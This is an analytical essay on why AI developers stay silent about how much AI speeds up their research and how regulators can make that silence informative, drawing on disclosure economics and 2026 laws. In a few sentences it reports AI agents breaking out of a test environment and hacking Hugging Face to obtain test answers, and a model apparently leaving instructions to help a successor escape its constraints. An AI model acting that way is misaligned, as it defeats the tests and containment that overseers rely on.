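The restaurants differ from Milgrom's salesman in two ways. The manager must decide before the inspection whether to post the grade, so a refusal can't be a reaction to a bad result, though the manager probably has some idea of how clean the kitchen is. The county also publishes the detailed violations either way, so a determined diner could work out the missing grade. Some restaurants probably didn't post out of inertia, because not posting was the default and the owner might not be there when the inspector arrived.

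The inspection data show what restaurants chose to do but give only indirect evidence of what diners inferred. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, diners might assume the best about an ungraded restaurant with outstanding reviews, perhaps thinking better of it than it deserves. Jin, one of the researchers, thought that a mix of graded and ungraded restaurants would confuse people.

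AI developers might countersignal too. If everyone can see that a developer's models are far behind and improving slowly, the developer gains little by publishing a low acceleration figure, and it might prefer not to remind its customers that it is behind. A regulator should therefore consider what else it knows about a silent developer before assuming that the developer is hiding something.

### How investors treat silent companies

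Professional investors have money at stake and plenty of practice. Matsumura, Prakash and Vera-Muñoz (2014), in *Firm-Value Effects of Carbon Emissions and Carbon Disclosures*, studied large American companies that could choose whether to report their carbon emissions between 2006 and 2008. Among those that reported, market value was about $212,000 lower for each additional thousand metric tons of emissions. The median company that reported was worth about $2.3 billion more than comparable companies that didn't.

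Investors evidently did not treat the silent companies as average. But the gap seems too large for emissions alone to explain. At $212,000 per thousand tons, $2.3 billion corresponds to nearly 11 million tons, about ten times what the median reporting company emitted. Investors may have taken silence as a sign of poor management in general, or the companies that reported may have been better in ways the comparison missed. The study is good evidence that markets value silent firms less, but weaker evidence that they draw the right conclusion about those firms' emissions.

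Managers withhold some information even when investors are suspicious. Researchers cannot count the earnings forecasts that managers withhold, so Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020) used a model of managers' decisions to estimate how often they withhold them. Farina and Leccese cite the study among their field evidence for strategic withholding. Such withholding does not necessarily mean that investors are naive, since managers in Dye's model withhold bad news even when investors reason perfectly.

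### Choosing among AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment whose subject is closest to AI. Participants worked through three kinds of task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score, and the data-quality score stood for how well the system would handle new cases. Some participants saw neither score, others saw only the accuracy score, and one group saw both.

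Without an accuracy score, participants used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. They knew the number of poor systems mattered but didn't adjust enough for it, and they learned little over ten rounds. Showing them the score didn't change how often they used AI, but it helped them pick better systems. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, though participants used the score less well when most systems were poor.

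The participants who saw both scores avoided the poor systems but still handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Erlei and colleagues put the loss from this reluctance at around 20%.

The experimenters, not the sellers, chose which scores to show, so participants had no reason to take the missing data-quality score as a sign of a bad system. The experiment tests how well people use incomplete information, which a regulator also has to do, but not how they interpret strategic silence. If sellers had chosen, participants would have had to realize that a seller with a good data-quality score would probably have shown it. The five-number experiments suggest that many would have missed this.

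### Would a regulator do better?

Unlike a moviegoer, a regulator can assign staff to study the problem for months, and they can read the theory instead of learning it by losing money. The receivers' mistake in the five-number game is easy to explain, and someone who has seen the explanation is less likely to assume that a silent developer is average.

But experts in a subject can still reason badly about uncertain evidence. Erlei and colleagues cite research on radiologists who made better decisions with AI when its prediction was certain, but didn't adjust their views properly when it was uncertain. A regulator's staff could likewise understand AI research well and still misjudge why a developer has published nothing.

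The laboratory finding about feedback is the hardest to apply to regulators. Participants who became skeptical could compare their guess with the hidden number, often many times, but a regulator has few developers to learn from. Suppose there are eight, half of them silent each year, and p is 0.75. The correct reading of silence is then 2.33, but the regulator begins by reading it as 2.0. Silent developers' true figures vary widely (with a standard deviation of about 0.54), so the regulator would need about eleven of them to be reasonably sure that 2.0 was too low. That would take nearly three years, even if every hidden figure came out and was exact. With a typical error of 0.5 in those figures, the regulator would need about twenty, which would take five years. By then, the range of plausible accelerations would probably have changed.

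Most hidden figures will never be revealed, and the ones that are will probably not be typical. METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report only because Anthropic let it see both. A regulator could learn from that comparison, but mainly about companies willing to give an evaluator access. If those companies have less to hide than others, the regulator will judge silence too favorably.

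Developers, meanwhile, get feedback each time they stay silent, because they can see whether the regulator inspects them, demands safeguards or does nothing. The film studios were in the same position and tripled their use of silence within a few years. Moviegoers could at least read reviews soon after a film opened, while a regulator may have no equivalent. With repeated contact, developers could therefore learn how much they can withhold faster than the regulator learns what they are withholding.

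Developers' expectations of the regulator also matter, because a skeptical regulator can go wrong by assuming that developers have reasoned as far as it has. Suppose the regulator follows Milgrom and reads silence as the worst case, 3.0, but developers expect it to treat silent developers as average. Those above 2.0 then stay silent. If every developer is informed, the silent ones average 2.5, and the regulator overestimates them by half a point on average.

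This problem almost disappears when many developers may have nothing to publish. At p = 0.75, the correct estimate is 2.30 if developers expect a naive regulator and 2.33 if they expect a perfectly skeptical one, so the regulator gets almost the same answer even if it is unsure how strategically developers think. At p = 0.99, the two estimates are 2.49 and 2.82, so developers' expectations matter much more. A regulator therefore needs to pay more attention to those expectations when it asks for data that every developer certainly has, such as dated benchmark scores, than when it asks for an estimate of acceleration.

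## What can a regulator do to make silence informative?

A regulator can make silence more informative by asking whether a figure exists, requiring developers to measure their research acceleration, taking evidence in confidence, or punishing withholding. Each remedy helps one of the assumptions behind unraveling hold, but some also give developers less reason to measure their acceleration at all.

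### Asking what exists

Dye's excuse works because the regulator doesn't know whether a silent developer has a figure. The least burdensome remedy is to make every developer say whether it has one. Suppose, as before, that acceleration is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.0 and 3.0 and that p is 0.75. If the regulator doesn't ask, half of all developers stay silent and the regulator estimates their acceleration at 2.33. If developers must answer truthfully, the quarter that have never measured say so, and the regulator estimates their acceleration at the average, 2.0. The others must admit to having a figure, so they no longer have an excuse for withholding it. Full unraveling follows, and all of them publish except perhaps the fastest.

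If a regulator asks only whether a developer has measured its research acceleration, a yes or no gives rivals nothing to copy. But a developer with a figure of 2.8 would like to answer no, so the regulator needs a way to catch false answers. The question also has to be precise, because a company could decide that an analyst's spreadsheet doesn't count as a measurement, or say it has no figure when it has several conflicting estimates. It would be better to ask for a dated list of every analysis the developer has made of its research pace, giving the method but not the result.

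Such a list would also help against selective publication. For the developer that published 1.5, which might have been the lowest of four measures, the regulator's estimate would fall from 1.85 to 1.5 if the list had one entry and rise to 2.06 if it had four.

A regulator can go further and require developers to measure, which raises p. Three disclosures among eight leading developers imply a p of roughly 0.61. If p rose to 0.99, the estimate after silence would rise from 2.23 to 2.82. A regulator could use the schedule that Charnock and colleagues suggest, in which developers report benchmark scores at each major update of an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Charnock and colleagues think the burden would be modest, because companies already run such tests for their releases.

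The regulator could then calculate the pace of improvement itself. It would need to choose the method in advance, because the result depends heavily on it. If a rule specified the benchmarks, the comparison period and the unreleased models to include, the developer could not choose them. Any fixed method will suit some companies badly, and the regulator would have to replace benchmarks as they became saturated.

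### Making withheld evidence visible

For its November assessment of Anthropic, METR had, and used, the right to say whether the company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

The evaluator's right to report whether its findings depend on redacted material is probably the more useful one. A reader who knows only that something is missing can't tell whether it matters. Readers can ignore the redactions if the findings don't depend on the missing material, but otherwise they have to decide how far to trust the evaluator.

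METR had worked under weaker terms shortly before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing and METR made only minor changes at its request, so readers lost very little. But a veto is most effective when nobody knows the review exists, so its absence goes unnoticed.

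Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that an evaluator has reviewed a developer, and the developer can veto publication of the result. This is Dye's model with p = 0.5. The developer vetoes any estimate above 2.17, so 41% of reviews are never published, and outsiders who see no review assume an estimate of only 2.17. If the developer has to announce the review when it begins, outsiders know that a result exists and can be fully suspicious if it isn't published.

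In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. The acceleration assessment came out three weeks later. If it hadn't, people would have noticed. A regulator could require such announcements and guarantee the evaluator's right to report redactions, so that neither depends on what a company is willing to offer its next evaluator.

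An evaluator's right to report redactions doesn't cover evidence that a company never put in the document. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no redactions that the company asked METR to comment on. But METR noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence that Anthropic only summarized, and METR did not review whether leaving out the rest was appropriate. Readers would have been wrong to infer from the lack of redactions that nothing was withheld. An evaluator should therefore also be free to list relevant evidence that a company left out.

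Lists seem to work better than explanations. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set their own triggers, and checked whether each developer's account of a revision identified what had changed. The accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes and did not mention 30% even in general terms. Developers did not clearly announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

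Zhu found fewer unannounced changes when a developer's account listed more separate items, but had only eight pairs of documents for this comparison. Zhu concludes that the law should require developers to list each change, since a justification explains why a document changed but not what changed. The same applies to redactions. A regulator can do much more with a list of the removed items, even one that describes them only by type, than with a justification such as "We removed commercially sensitive information."

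### Taking evidence in confidence

Confidentiality lowers the disclosure cost, as in the earlier example where a drop from 0.5 to 0.1 moved the cutoff from 2.0 to 2.8. It also changes what developers want to report. When half of developers want to look fast and half want to look slow, a regulator learns nothing from public silence, even if every developer has a figure. But investors never see a confidential report, so looking fast in one gains a developer nothing with them. All developers then have the same reason to look slow, and the regulator can again read a refusal as a sign of high acceleration.

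Developers that want to impress investors are the most willing to publish high figures, but they have no such motive to report them confidentially. If confidential reporting is voluntary and p is 0.75, every informed developer with a figure above 2.33 stays silent. A regulator that replaced public disclosure with a voluntary private channel could therefore lose the high figures that developers now publish. It should either make private reports compulsory or use them to supplement public disclosure.

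The value of confidential evidence also depends on what the office that receives it can do with it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) object in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI. A report that stays inside a small state agency creates most of the burden of reporting but little of the benefit, particularly when national security is at stake. They propose letting states share the information with governors, legislatures and the federal government, and note that the EU's AI Act allows sharing with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

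Officials could also publish industry-wide averages, which Chan and colleagues recommend considering. With so few developers, an average gives each company limited confidentiality. If three companies report and the published average is 2.0, a company with a figure of 1.9 can work out that the other two average 2.05. With only two companies, each could calculate the other's figure exactly. An average also makes it harder to see which companies stayed silent, unless the regulator names the ones it includes.

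### Penalties and subpoenas

A regulator can also penalize developers who withhold information. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There Are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who may owe buyers damages if it later emerges that he withheld information. Damages also make silence more attractive in one way, because buyers who expect compensation for hidden bad news will pay more for a silent seller's asset. A fine paid to the state avoids this side effect.

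The acceleration example can also include a fine. The expected penalty is the chance that the regulator discovers a hidden figure, multiplied by the size of the fine in the same units as the regulator's estimate. A developer at the cutoff is now indifferent between publishing its figure and staying silent, which results in the regulator's estimate after silence plus the expected penalty. The results below use p = 0.75.

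| Expected penalty | Cutoff | Informed developers that withhold | Estimate after silence | Average gain from measuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 33% | 2.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 2.52 | 24% | 2.32 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 2.74 | 13% | 2.24 | 0.26 |
| 1.0 | 3.00 | 0% | 2.00 | 0 |

Heavier penalties make silence less suspicious, because more of the developers that stay silent really have nothing to disclose. At an expected penalty of 1.0, this is true of all of them, so the regulator can estimate a silent developer's acceleration at the average.

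The fine has to be much larger than the expected penalty. If the regulator discovers one hidden figure in ten, an expected penalty of 1.0 requires a fine that hurts the developer as much as a ten-point rise in the regulator's estimate, which is five times the width of the range. California's SB 53, which regulates the most capable AI models, caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a company that spends billions on computing. Better detection would help more than a larger fine. Letting employees safely report hidden figures, or letting inspectors search dated records, could raise the chance of discovery several times over.

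The most direct remedy is to compel the developer to hand over the evidence. After METR's assessment, the journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz endorsed the idea and said Congress should want to see the full report and everything else the company and Amodei know.

A subpoena works regardless of the developer's motives, what it thinks the regulator will infer, or whether publication would help its rivals. It can also reach emails and drafts that show whether the developer ever made an estimate. Even an unused power to subpoena makes silence more informative, because it raises the chance that a hidden figure will come out.

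Whether Congress uses the power depends on politics. In August 2026, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including one about whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. They were in the minority and could not make the companies' chief executives testify without the Republican Speaker's support (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. The British committee chaired by Byrne has so far relied on written requests to Anthropic.

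A subpoena can obtain only information that already exists. If nobody at a company has calculated how much AI speeds up its research, Congress would get benchmark scores and usage logs, and would need staff who could analyze them.

Subpoenaing only Anthropic would also discourage other developers from letting evaluators in. Congress knows that the redacted evidence exists because Anthropic let METR in and let it say so, and a company that never let an evaluator in would face no subpoena. Arnold and Llerena point out that voluntary incident reporting has the same problem, because companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. Congress could avoid this by demanding the same kinds of records from every leading developer at once.

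### Why a duty to disclose can discourage measurement

Raising penalties creates a serious problem because it reduces what developers gain by measuring their acceleration, as the last column of the penalty table shows. With no penalty, a developer that hasn't measured gets an estimate of 2.33. One that measures can publish a good result and hide a bad one, which lowers its average estimate to 1.89, a gain of 0.44. This gain disappears when the penalty is high enough to make every informed developer publish.

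Requiring disclosure can leave buyers with less information, as Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) described in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*. In their model, buyers cannot see whether a seller has tested its product. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers are suspicious of a seller that shows no test result, so the seller tests and publishes. If the law requires sellers to disclose whatever they know, a seller with no result can credibly say that it never tested, so it may choose not to test.

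The acceleration example works the same way. Suppose measuring costs a developer the equivalent of 0.1 points in the regulator's estimate, and the regulator can't tell which developers have measured.

| Rule and situation | Estimate if the developer doesn't measure | Average estimate if it does | Gain before the cost of measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, no other developer measures | 2.00 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
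| Voluntary, p is 0.75 | 2.33 | 1.89 | 0.44 |
| Voluntary, all others measure | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Developers must publish any figure they have | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

When disclosure is voluntary, measuring is worth more than its cost of 0.1 whatever the other developers do. They all therefore measure, and because the regulator knows this, unraveling leads them to disclose their figures. When developers must publish what they find, measuring still costs 0.1 but gains them nothing on average. Nobody measures, so the regulator gets no figures even though the disclosure law is perfectly enforced.

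A trigger for safeguards gives developers another reason not to measure. Suppose the regulator imposes safeguards on developers whose acceleration is 2.4 or higher, and estimates acceleration at 2.0 for those that haven't measured it. A developer that doesn't measure avoids the safeguards, while one that measures and must publish the result has a 30% chance of facing them. The developer would therefore choose not to measure even if measuring were free.

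Two later papers give reasons for and against compulsory disclosure. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, argued that sellers allowed to withhold bad news have too strong an incentive to acquire information, since part of their gain is a better price at the buyer's expense. The gains in the table are of this kind because they come from looking slower, not from being safer. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found that compulsory disclosure is better for consumers if what firms know is fixed. But firms learn more about their products' risks when they can stay silent about bad results, so voluntary disclosure can be better overall.

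This may matter little for AI, because developers have their own strong reasons to track their research. They need to know which tools work, how to divide their chips between projects and what to tell investors. No plausible disclosure law would stop a company from testing its models.

A company can more easily do without an overall estimate of acceleration, and its lawyers may advise against making one if it has to go to a regulator. The danger that a company won't make an estimate is therefore greatest for the number a safety regulator most wants. The regulator can partly avoid this problem by asking for the underlying records and calculating the estimate itself.

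### When a duty to measure solves the problem

If the law requires developers to measure as well as disclose, they can no longer avoid reporting by remaining ignorant of their own figures. In the example, every developer pays 0.1 and the regulator sees every figure. This works only if the regulator can check that each developer measured properly.

Unless the law sets a standard for accuracy, developers can comply by measuring badly. Suppose a developer's measurement is so noisy that the regulator moves its own estimate only halfway from 2.0 toward the reported figure. A reported 2.6 then counts as 2.3, which is below the trigger of 2.4, and only a report of 2.8 or more would set it off. If reported figures are equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.0 and 3.0, the chance of that is 10%, compared with 30% for an accurate measurement.

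Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law requires a company to report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has an incentive to skip it or do it less rigorously. They recommend minimum requirements and periodic deadlines that don't depend on a product launch. METR has argued that regular reporting also removes the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release.

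Requiring developers to measure the pace of model improvement would work fairly well, because they already have dated benchmark scores that an evaluator can check. A law that required them to measure how much of the acceleration is due to AI would mostly produce guesses, since even METR could only guess at that share for Anthropic.

Where a regulator can't impose a duty, it may be able to get a similar effect by saying in advance how it will treat developers that haven't measured. Suppose it estimates them at 2.5 instead of 2.0. Measuring then lowers the regulator's estimate of a developer by 0.5 on average, even if the developer must publish the result. If safeguards are triggered at 2.4, a developer that doesn't measure is certain to face them, while one that does has a 70% chance of avoiding them. However, the regulator would knowingly overestimate unmeasured developers, which is hard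 on a small company with slow progress and few staff to spare. A court might also ask what evidence justified the 2.5.

### What the law required in December 2026

None of the main laws on advanced AI clearly requires developers to report how much AI speeds up their research, though several cover related subjects.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, and to send the state quarterly summaries of these assessments. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks for a report on each model. Under Measure 7.1, the report must describe how the developer uses the model, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". According to Charnock and colleagues, neither text specifies what developers should disclose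 about models they deploy internally. A developer could comply with Measure 7.1 by writing that its engineers use a model to write code and monitor training runs, without saying how much the model speeds up their work.

According to Charnock and colleagues, New York's RAISE Act also requires non-public reports about internal use. Illinois's SB 315 seems to give that state similar information, since Arnold and Llerena complain about information locked away in an Illinois agency.

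| Rule | Relevant reporting | Acceleration figure required? | Must a developer explain its absence? | Who sees the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Quarterly summaries of internal-use risk | No | No | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | Reports on internal use | Apparently not | Apparently not | State officials |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Apparently internal-use assessments | Apparently not | Apparently not | State officials |
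| EU Code, Measure 7.1 | How developers use each model, including in AI development | No | No | The European AI Office |
| US framework of June 2026 | Voluntary access to models before release | Not public | Not public | The federal government |

The three state laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define identically. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, but this counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the definition covers even the July 2026 incident in which agents built on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to get the test answers. A doubling in the pace of research is clearly not reportable, because by itself it causes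 no such harm and involves no deception.

SB 53 does require some withholding to be visible. A developer may redact the documents that the law requires it to publish, for example to protect trade secrets, but it must describe the character of each redaction and justify it as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years. This resembles METR's right to report redactions, except that the developer writes the description. The rule applies only to information that belonged in the document, so it doesn't cover an acceleration figure that no rule required.

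Developers also have some freedom to change their own triggers. California requires them to publish a modified safety framework, with a justification, within thirty days of the change, and the EU Code requires signatories to send each update to the AI Office. Zhu notes that neither requires them to identify every change.

An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary federal framework. According to a Lawfare analysis, it would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether any developer reports acceleration under it. Anthropic says it has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. An evaluator could ask about acceleration, but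 the pledge doesn't oblige a company to answer.

A regulator can therefore infer very little when any of these reports omits an acceleration figure. A developer might leave the figure out because it is high, because the developer never estimated it, or because nobody asked. Adding one question to the existing forms, on whether the developer has estimated its acceleration and what it found, would rule out the last explanation with almost no extra work.

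### Should the figures be public?

OpenAI has called for rules that would require developers to track acceleration publicly. Anthropic has put more weight on outside evaluators. In its October announcement, it argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Each proposal resembles what the company behind it already does, so neither company would have to change much under its own proposal.

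Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a good case for publishing the evidence. She writes about the risk that people lose control of AI, and worries that people are discussing audits of AI companies that the science can't yet support. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. If evaluators report only their judgments, other researchers can't test their methods, and standards won't develop. The same argument applies to acceleration. METR's alternative analyses gave results ranging from almost no acceleration to nearly three times the old pace, and outsiders can't fully check METR's choice among them while the best evidence is redacted.

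Publication can do harm beyond a company's commercial interests. Charnock and colleagues warn that if one developer reveals a large shift of computing power toward internal research, others may feel compelled to follow. A law meant to help society cope with fast progress could therefore speed it up. Giving sensitive facts to the regulator first and to the public later would help, but a delay of several months is long when research is moving at twice its former speed.

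Leaving disclosure voluntary preserves developers' incentive to measure and lets companies and evaluators try different methods before a law fixes one. But voluntary reporting has produced useful figures from only a few companies, and a regulator can't compare those companies with developers that publish nothing.

The best arrangement is probably for the regulator to require developers to publish a headline figure, such as the pace of model improvement calculated by a common method, and to submit the supporting evidence in confidence. Outside researchers would not see some of that evidence, but the regulator could publish the name of each company that filed a report and the items it left blank. Outsiders would then at least know which companies had stayed silent and on which items.
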